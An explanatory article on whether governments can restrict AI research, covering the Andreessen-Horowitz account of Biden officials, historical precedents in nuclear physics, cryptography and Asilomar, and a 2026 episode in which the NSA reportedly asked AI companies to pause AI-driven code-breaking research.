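# Whether States Can Restrict AI Research, and Treaties Between AI and Non-AI States

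## What would a state have to restrict to restrict AI research?

AI research is the work of finding better ways to build and train artificial intelligence systems. A government may want to restrict it to deny a rival an advantage, or because it fears the research will lead to AI that people cannot control. It could use measures ranging from domestic secrecy rules to treaties among many countries. All of these are hard to enforce because much of AI research is mathematics, which people can carry in their heads and send anywhere in seconds.

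Much of the public argument over whether a state could restrict AI research goes back to a story that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told on a podcast in July 2024. The two venture capitalists were explaining why they were endorsing Donald Trump, and one reason was a conversation with officials in the Biden White House. They had argued to the officials that regulating AI technology itself, rather than its uses, would end in bans on kinds of higher mathematics. By Andreessen's account, which he called verbatim (Fortune, 2024), the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and "that research vanished", and that it could do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen took this to mean that linear algebra might become a state secret.

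In December 2024, Andreessen repeated the story in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, this time setting it in the Cold War (The Free Press, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*). The meetings had taken place that May and left him "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He told the podcaster Joe Rogan about a plan for a small number of large AI companies under full government control, with no room for startups (Washington Examiner, *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*).

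Horowitz remembers a milder exchange than Andreessen does. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), he recalled telling an official that AI is mathematics at its core, and that regulating models therefore means outlawing some mathematics or limiting how much of it people may do. The official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s, some of it still secret. Horowitz added that he does not know which physics the official meant. In his account the official says only that the government could impose such limits, while in Andreessen's the official also says when it would.

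The meetings happened. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes the July podcast, in which the partners list the people they had met, including the chief of staff Jeff Zients, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They do not attribute the remark to any of these three. In March 2025, The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) asked Ben Buchanan, who had been the White House special adviser on AI, about Andreessen's account. Buchanan had met Andreessen once, remembered a talk about startups and competition, and pointed to the administration's record of favouring competition. But the clip that Klein played concerned the plan for two or three companies, so Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied the part about classifying mathematics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rejected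 the claim about a few protected companies in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, saying "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," but his reply did not address the mathematics either.

Some official probably did say something of the kind, since two people who were there agree on the gist, though they are business partners who were making a political case. It is much less likely that the remark described a policy. Buchanan says the administration's only compulsory step was to make the top few laboratories share the results of their safety tests. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the administration published a report that found no evidence yet to justify limits on models that anyone can download. A government about to make the mathematics secret would be unlikely to leave the finished models unrestricted. The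 official could still have been describing a power the government had but was not using, and whether any state has such a power depends on what it would have to control.

### What AI progress is made of

A language model is a very large formula. It turns a piece of text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by tables of other numbers, and arrives at a probability for each word that might come next. The numbers in the tables are the model weights, and training is the search for good ones. The developer runs text through the model, measures the error *L* of its predictions, and nudges every weight *w* in the direction that reduces the error:

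*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∇*L*(*w*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* is a small step size. The computer repeats this step many times. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described this method, called gradient descent, in 1847. Multiplying the tables of numbers is part of the linear algebra that engineering students learn in their first years.

Compute, data and algorithms decide how good the resulting model is. Compute is the number of operations the developer can run, which depends on chips, electricity and time. Data is the text, images and worked examples that the model learns from. Algorithms are the choices about method, such as the shape of the formula, how to set the step size, and how to reward good answers once the model can produce some. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats these as the primary drivers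 of progress, following a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

AI research is hard to restrict because its inputs can substitute for one another. If someone finds a training method that needs half the operations, a laboratory can train a model that used to require twice as many chips as it has. A government that freezes the number of chips therefore slows progress but doesn't end it, because better algorithms and data keep increasing what those chips can do. Scher concludes that a durable halt would have to cover chips, algorithms and data.

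Finding better algorithms also takes compute, though often not much. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less than the capacity of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of hardware, or about 10²¹ operations in total. At the chip's peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight H100s can perform that many operations in about a day and a half. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary household owns, but far too few for an inspector to find reliably.

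That figure somewhat overstates what a lone researcher can do. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher points to work showing that several of the most consequential innovations differ in benefit between small and large scales. Someone therefore has to spend heavily to learn which ideas are worth keeping, and that spending is visible. How tightly compute limits research on the most capable general-purpose systems is still disputed.

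A state would also have to restrict the people who combine these inputs. Scher's estimates of how many people matter to frontier AI range from thousands, counting technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure, and a state could keep a list of that many people. The list would become less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a system can be copied at will and a small one can run on a home computer. Scher notes that this change would also help regulators, since close surveillance of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of scientists.

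### Four meanings of "AI mathematics"

Horowitz's argument that regulating models means regulating mathematics relies on a phrase that covers several different things, some of which a state has a much better chance of withholding than others.

The oldest is the mathematics in the textbooks, such as linear algebra, probability and gradient descent. No state can withhold it, because it is in every university library and people who design bridges or forecast the weather use it daily. A government could regulate AI without withholding it. A cap on the number of operations in a training run limits how much arithmetic a company does for one purpose, but doesn't restrict the mathematics itself. Such a cap outlaws mathematics only in the sense that a limit on the size of a bomb outlaws chemistry, though Horowitz does count it as outlawing mathematics ("you can't do enough math").

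Published training methods include the transformer, the design behind most language models, which Google researchers made public in 2017, and the many refinements that companies and universities have described since. A government cannot make these methods secret again, but it can stop new refinements from being published, so that public knowledge slowly falls behind the frontier. It can also forbid people to use published methods, which does not depend on secrecy, much as states punish the manufacture of drugs whose synthesis any chemist can look up.

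A state could most plausibly withhold unpublished company methods. Leading laboratories already keep these secret for commercial reasons, so official secrecy would reinforce existing practice. But that practice is loose. Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that people at the right San Francisco house party do not share the model but do talk, to some degree, about their techniques, which have tremendous value. Horowitz argues in *Ben Horowitz* (2026), an interview summary published by his firm, a16z, that secrecy at Google and OpenAI was always a delusion because the companies employ so many Chinese nationals. However, he invests in companies that gain from openness, and the presence of foreign staff does not by itself show that secrets leave with them. Independent discovery is a harder problem than leaks, because a capable team may work out a method it cannot read. Buchanan said that DeepSeek's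 engineers were doing exactly the same kind of efficiency work as their American counterparts.

Finally, a state would have to restrict the new results that AI systems themselves produce, such as a proof, a faster algorithm, or a weakness in a cipher. It can act early, because at first the result exists only on the servers of the company whose model found it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had such results in mind in 2026 when it asked AI companies to pause research on cryptography. But anyone with a comparable model can ask it the same question and may get the same answer, without knowing that the result was secret. The secret is therefore likely to last about as long as the company's lead over its closest competitor.

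So officials could still withhold only the newest mathematics, and the company that developed it usually has it before the government does. Buchanan counts this as a break with the past century, when the US Defense Department funded the development of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, radar, GPS and the early internet. That funding gave the government an understanding of each technology and influence over its direction. With AI, the government has neither by default, and would have to ask private firms and universities for them, buy them or compel their provision.

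Model weights are a product of the mathematics, stored as a file of numbers that one company can guard or delete. Techdirt recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic switch off two models and had OpenAI limit the release of another. The administration was restricting products, so it did not have to decide whether anyone could keep the underlying methods secret.

### Instruments and aims

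Governments have a range of instruments, most of them older than AI:

- Classification: officials declare information secret and punish those who disclose it. The strictest form is the US "born secret" rule, which treats nuclear weapons design information as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.
- Secrecy orders: a patent office forbids an inventor to disclose what a patent application describes.
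- Review before publication: researchers submit their papers to an official body that can delay, cut or block them.
- Security clearances: only people whom the state has vetted may join a project or see its results.
- Export licences: a company needs permission to send technology abroad or, under the rule on "deemed exports", to release it to a foreign person at home.
- Limits on chips: the state controls who may buy AI hardware, where it stands or what it runs.
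- Limits on movement: the state refuses visas to foreign researchers or stops its own from leaving.
- Criminal bans: the law makes specified research an offence, whether or not its content is secret.
- Treaties: states promise one another to apply some of these measures and agree on ways to check.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how such measures would fare in American courts, distinguishes restricting research from licensing models. Under a licensing scheme, a developer must show that a system is safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling access to it, much as a drug company must before it sells a drug. Classification applies to research findings, and would let agencies treat publishing a training method like publishing any other state secret. In the paper's comparison with nuclear weapons, chips are the fissile material of the future and "algorithmic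 advances are the nuclear science". This comparison gives limited reassurance that research can be restricted because, as the paper also notes, scientists had openly discovered the basic physics of the bomb in the preceding decades, and a bomb-maker then needed infrastructure. AI developers need infrastructure too, but half of those algorithmic innovations needed no more than eight chips.

These instruments serve different aims, which the Andreessen story blurs. Stopping research means ensuring that nobody does it. Containing research means letting some people do it while keeping the results from everyone else. Delaying research means making the work happen or spread later, while accepting that it eventually will.

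Classification contains research by keeping it from outsiders. American weapons physics continued inside government laboratories, where outsiders couldn't see it, although in Andreessen's account the secret physics "vanished". Horowitz's objection that secrecy "didn't work", because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway, is also about containment. It doesn't establish how much secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb, and it has no bearing on a ban under which no country does the work.

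Criminal bans aim to stop research but will often only delay it. If the kind of agreement that MIRI proposes came into force, Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a year's advance would then take ten to a hundred years. Progress would probably fall less than that, because the most determined researchers would be the most likely to continue and AI systems could do part of their work. Containment fails for good against a rival that learns the secret method, but a ban can still work after a leak, because a person who knows a forbidden method still needs chips, colleagues and money to do much with it.

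A restriction can be meant only to cause delay. On The Ezra Klein Show, Buchanan defended the American limits on chip sales to China as a way to slow China and create a lead, which the United States could ideally use to work on safety and on coordination, perhaps with China itself. By that standard, the controls succeed if they create a useful amount of time and somebody uses it. Evidence that Chinese companies still build good models doesn't show whether the controls have succeeded.

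The aims can also conflict. A state that keeps its AI research secret to stay ahead has a strong reason to continue it, and the secrecy gives rivals reason to assume the worst and speed up their own work. If that state later wants everyone to stop, it has to let foreign inspectors into laboratories it has long kept closed to outsiders.

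## Have governments held back a science or a branch of mathematics before?

The official in Andreessen's story cited nuclear physics, which is the best evidence that a state can suppress part of a science. But physicists began keeping their work secret on their own, before the government did. When they asked the US government for help in 1940, an admiral suggested that they arrange whatever censorship they thought necessary among themselves.

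### The physicists' own censorship

At the end of 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause at least one more, the result would be a self-sustaining chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about something like this since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely.

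Szilard's plan would let scientists delay publication without losing credit for their discoveries. They would send their papers to the journals as usual, to fix the date of discovery, and the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. By early April 1939 several leading American and British physicists had agreed, including a reluctant Fermi.

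The plan failed because one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, refused to join. Joliot's group had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and on 22 April it published an estimate of three to four per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that an American group had sent to a journal too early. Weart found that Joliot also refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. The French estimate helped start official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

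A second attempt succeeded a year later, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a scientific committee to write to journal editors, and within weeks his colleagues were reading every American paper on fission before publication. They approved the harmless papers and withheld the rest. In March 1946 the editor of the *Physical Review* forwarded 18 withheld letters and articles for publication, including two on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

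Breit was slightly too late to stop the publication of one result. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reporting that uranium struck by neutrons turns into neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Louis Turner at Princeton had already predicted the remaining steps and had agreed to hold his paper back. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission, so an appeal to fission researchers would have had no effect on them.

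The most famous withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and in spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the number secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard and the result was withheld. The Germans made their own measurement, gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, also suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently.

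Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) have since considerably weakened this story. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, they translated the German reports and recalculated the measurements with modern values. Physicists express neutron absorption as a cross-section, here in millibarns (mb), with larger values meaning more absorption. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 mb. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured 9.2 mb for the best German graphite and estimated about 7.5 mb for pure carbon, whose true value is about 3.2 mb. Fermi and Anderson's figure of 3.0 mb would have exposed that mistake.

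But Bothe was right about the graphite he had. Even with the corrected value, 7.7 mb, it was at the very edge of being usable, because it contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any sample Fermi considered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months. The German army acknowledged the impurity in its review of February 1942 but rejected graphite anyway, since nobody in Germany could make it purer. Imports of clean American petroleum coke, the raw material, had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi and Anderson had the measurement that was later withheld. The Americans succeeded only after they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. Withholding the measurement therefore probably did little to hinder Germany. Publishing it might have sent German physicists looking for better carbon a year earlier, but Germany was short of coke for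 its steelworks.

### Born secret

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, replaced voluntary silence with army security. Staff learned only what their own task required, a rule that Quist says significantly delayed the work at least once and that did not stop Soviet spies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that the researcher Katja Grace credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best, and that the philosopher Toby Ord is more sceptical. Ord infers from the spying that even security as tight as the bomb laboratory's would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. American secrecy accounts for at most those four years, and the Soviet Union spent much of that time building reactors and plants it would have needed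 even with the complete American files.

Many Manhattan Project scientists had expected that the ideas behind the bomb could not be kept secret. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to tell policymakers this, and that many nations could make bombs if they had the fissionable material (CERN Courier). In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who opposed scientific secrecy set out to show that the ideas could be worked out independently. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how they started from the government's published report, worked out further ideas from it, and had a book ready by early 1946, which displeased the War Department. Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who worked on declassification, quoted a committee that did not believe concealing science could serve American security in the long term.

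The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist explains that Congress could not find a line between the two, so the final Act restricted nearly everything. Its category of "Restricted Data" covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power. This is the origin of the born-secret rule, under which information enters the category automatically and officials can only release it. A private physicist may legally work out a piece of Restricted Data but then has no right to tell anyone about it.

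Industry soon wanted reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the born-secret rule but made release easier. Officials could now publish data that posed no "undue risk" to security, whereas the earlier Act had barred any publication that would harm it. Companies could apply for permits to use secret data in their business.

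For years the government enforced the rule mostly by asking people to comply. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies dropped their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to.

Requests could not stop people from working things out. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate and by his own account a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium better. According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified his design and made it illegal to distribute.

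Three years later the journalist Howard Morland interviewed scientists and government employees and wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. It argued that although the facts were public, Morland had put together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979) a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case after others published essentially the same information. The injunction had delayed publication by about six months. The case left open whether courts would uphold such an order as constitutional today.

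The cases of Phillips and Morland make it possible to separate the effect of secrecy from that of controlling material. The main ideas of bomb design have been public for more than four decades. In that time no group outside a government is known to have built a bomb, and Mark and Scher count only nine states that have. Phillips had a design but no plutonium, and to get some he would have needed a reactor and a plant to process its fuel, both large, expensive and easy to notice. Most of the lasting restraint must therefore come from the difficulty of getting the material. Secrecy still contributes, since a student's drawing is far from a tested weapon and many engineering details remain classified. It has probably been most useful where it protected methods of making the material, as with the centrifuges.

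### Ciphers

Cryptography, the design and breaking of codes, is a closer precedent for AI research because it is mathematics and needs no rare material. To restrict it, the American government first used a law designed for machines, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the act, the Patent Office checks applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends those it flags to the defence agencies. If an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys risks fines, prison and loss of the patent. The agency can renew the order every year.

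Such orders are common. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reports that the number in force rose from 3,435 in 1951 to 6,149 in 1958. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) gives a recent average of 6,115. Most cover work that the government did or paid for. Orders on outsiders, known as "John Doe" orders, have lately averaged about 15 a year, though the Federation of American Scientists counted 43 in 2018.

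The Act works well for government contractors who don't want to publish, but badly against professors, because it applies only to people who seek a patent. Anyone willing to give up ownership can publish the idea. American patent law even lets inventors publish first and apply up to a year later, and Nestor argues that a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this loophole.

The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, ran into this limit in the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical method for doing it. British government mathematicians had discovered essentially the same method in 1973 and kept it secret. Nobody leaked it, but outsiders found it for themselves about four years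 later.

In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist, and on an invention by a group led by Carl Nicolai. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already been published. He also conceded that the government had no power to classify private research beyond what the patent and export laws gave it.

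The NSA also tried funding. From 1977 it reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research. A Senate committee looked into complaints and found no pressure on the foundation to refuse grants, but thought the vagueness of the rules was itself bad for scholarship. In August 1980, the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his project. Inman telephoned the next day to say the NSA would like to fund them instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency might later want to classify his results, and spoke of a "very frightening collusion" between the two agencies.

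The dispute ended in a compromise similar to Breit's. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA staff proposed that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could ignore its requests. Breit's reviewers had relied on a shared fear of Hitler, but cryptographers had no such reason to defer to the NSA, and open research in cryptography kept growing.

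Export controls on encryption had more effect, because they applied to products. American law treated encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the 1990s the government generally allowed exports only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all in days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. Many American customers also got the weaker version, because companies disliked maintaining two.

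In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed another compromise, the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt communications strongly but let government agencies hold a copy of every key for use when the law allowed. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that technology companies and security researchers opposed the chip, and that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in its design. The administration eventually abandoned it. Castro writes for a think tank that campaigns against such restrictions, but nobody disputes the outcome.

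By 2000 the administration had given up most of the export controls as well. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, foreign firms were willing to sell it, and programmers had printed their code in books, which they could legally send abroad to be scanned. A court had also ruled that source code was speech, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The controls had kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, though anyone who wanted to read the mathematics could still do so.

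### Asilomar

Biologists tried voluntary restraint in peacetime, when they had no secrets to protect. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another, until they understood the dangers better. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with graded rules. The rules called for more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them for riskier experiments, and ruled out a few kinds of experiment entirely. The next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

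The pause lasted about seven months and restricted laboratory work but not publication, which made it much easier to accept than Szilard's plan. Biologists lost little by waiting, because their competitors were waiting too and the date of the meeting was set. Few companies yet had money at stake. But Asilomar restrained only people who wanted to be careful. At the time, the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972, was setting up a secret programme that used the new genetics to make them.

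### What made restriction hold, and whether AI has it

The longest-lasting restraint in these cases came from a scarce physical input. AI also depends on one, chips, and the comparison with plutonium is fair for the largest training runs. It is weaker for research, much of which needs only a few chips. AI developers can also keep using better methods to reduce the number of chips they need, while a bomb designer can save some plutonium but can never do without it. A leaked idea in AI therefore weakens control of the physical input, which Phillips's design did not do. Plutonium also has few lawful buyers, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, as critics of the nuclear analogy point out in Hatz's review.

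Secrecy was also easier because there were few experts. In early 1939 only Joliot's group and the one at Columbia were doing the crucial neutron experiments, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate. Even with so few people involved, a single refusal defeated the first pact. AI research involves tens of thousands of people by Scher's estimate, and they can post papers online without going through an editor. The newest methods are a partial exception, because only a handful of companies develop them and a government could meet with all of them at once. But researchers could still reveal something important without knowing it, as McMillan and Abelson did when they published a step towards plutonium. A result that makes AI training cheaper may look like a minor technical improvement until someone tries it at scale.

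Commercial demand worked against restriction every time it appeared. It loosened the Atomic Energy Act within eight years and did much to end the export controls on encryption. By that measure AI looks like the hardest case to restrict, since private companies build it for sale. They would resist any rule that stopped them from selling, but they might readily agree to withhold a discovery. They already leave more and more of their methods unpublished for commercial reasons, as Barnett and Scher observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). A company that sold encryption software in the 1990s gave the customer a program that a competent engineer could take apart, whereas an AI company can sell answers from a model on its own servers and keep the training method secret. For this reason, the NSA could get further with a request to three AI companies in 2026 than it had with the professors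 of the 1970s.

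## What happened when the NSA asked AI companies to pause cryptography research?

The NSA's request concerned the part of cryptography that looks for ways to break codes. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely slow to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a useful time. Cryptographers trust these systems because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and failed, but nobody has proved that none exists. A single new idea could therefore weaken the encryption of banks, messaging services and armies at once. In 2026 AI models started to produce results of this kind.

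### From open publication to a pause

On 28 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. It had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Mythos Preview model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, but neither result endangered a system in use.

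Anthropic published both results in full, after telling HAWK's designers in June and giving advance copies of the papers to the US government and other companies. It also asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world effect, and thought academics, government and industry should work out the answer together.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government was already discussing that question in private over the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this research.

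The dates of the pauses come from two anonymous people who spoke to Reuters, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Google brought its cryptography research to a near standstill in November. OpenAI also paused, but the report doesn't give a date. (Oreskovic's *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (2026) retells the Reuters report but gives October as OpenAI's date, probably confusing it with Anthropic's.) The public learned of a pause only at the end of November, when The Information reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics, according to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026).

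On 30 November, well into its reported pause, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The papers suggest techniques for tackling the lattice problems on which those standards depend, but Kelley (2026) points out in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that they do not indicate that the standards are weak or broken at this time. The pause did not stop all publication on code-breaking, though Anthropic may have finished this work before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption already in wide use.

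### The December warnings

On 2 December the NSA advised everyone who runs American national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, methods that should resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the notice, in which the agency disclosed that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they could.

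Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing on something he could not yet fully describe. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or its widely used alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat, but that researchers expected the attacks to improve. The price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply.

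Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, did not affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

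### Asked, directed or neither

Accounts differ on what the government did. The two people who spoke to Reuters said that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei also describes a request, but attributes it to the administration and says it is unclear whether every company complied. According to a timeline by the cryptographer Paul Grubbs in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December that the NSA had asked the laboratories to pause and to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) goes further, saying that the NSA directed the companies to limit their research and that it cut academics off from AI tools for studying encryption.

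The NSA gave a third version on 8 December, when it disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In Grubbs's summary, the agency said it was working with the laboratories to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied wanting to slow technological progress.

The best-supported version is that the NSA made a request, since sources close to the talks described one to reporters at several outlets. The NSA's denial, as Grubbs summarises it, is compatible with their reports, because an agency can ask for a pause in one small field without wanting to slow technology in general. However, the companies were less free to refuse than Joliot was in 1939. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and compares its unpublicised checks to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that needs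 the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason to agree to the NSA's requests.

### The proposed rules

The NSA has also sent the companies draft rules that would go further than a pause. According to Geo News, people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant finding in AI code-breaking. Companies would also have to limit their commercial users' ability to search cryptographic algorithms for weaknesses.

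Reuters could not find out whether the government means these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Their scope matters most. Rules for a few teams inside AI companies would resemble the conditions that defence contractors already accept, but rules for anyone who studies ciphers using AI would extend to mathematics departments, and the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The NSA is also an odd choice of regulator, since the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography. Either agency would need a legal basis that would survive a First Amendment challenge.

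Under a clearance rule, the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it, one of the Reuters sources said. The companies employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans.

The first-look rule raises a different problem, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. An agency that learns of a weakness before anyone else can warn the public, or it can keep quiet and use it to spy. Castro recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed secret NSA efforts to undermine cryptography, including its influence on a federal standard for generating keys, which the standards agency later withdrew. According to VandeHei, the NSA did warn the public in 2026, and sooner than the companies expected. That counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot know what it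 would do with a weakness that only it had seen.

On 8 December, Anthropic barred its customers from using Claude to build new attacks on widely used cryptography (Constantin, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, 2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that AI was improving rapidly at mathematics and cryptography and that "our safeguards need to keep pace" (TechSpot, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*, 2026).

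Grubbs quotes the new policy, which also forbids customers "to solve the mathematical problems" on which the security of that cryptography relies. This comes close to the ban on work in an area of mathematics that Andreessen feared, but Anthropic, a private company, imposed it through its terms of service, and it binds only people who use the company's model. Even customers whom Anthropic has vetted for security work must comply. The company admits that its filters may block legitimate research in number theory and the design of new ciphers, but expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on cryptographers, who are such a small share of users that they could lose most of their access without raising it much.

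### Whether a pause helps defenders

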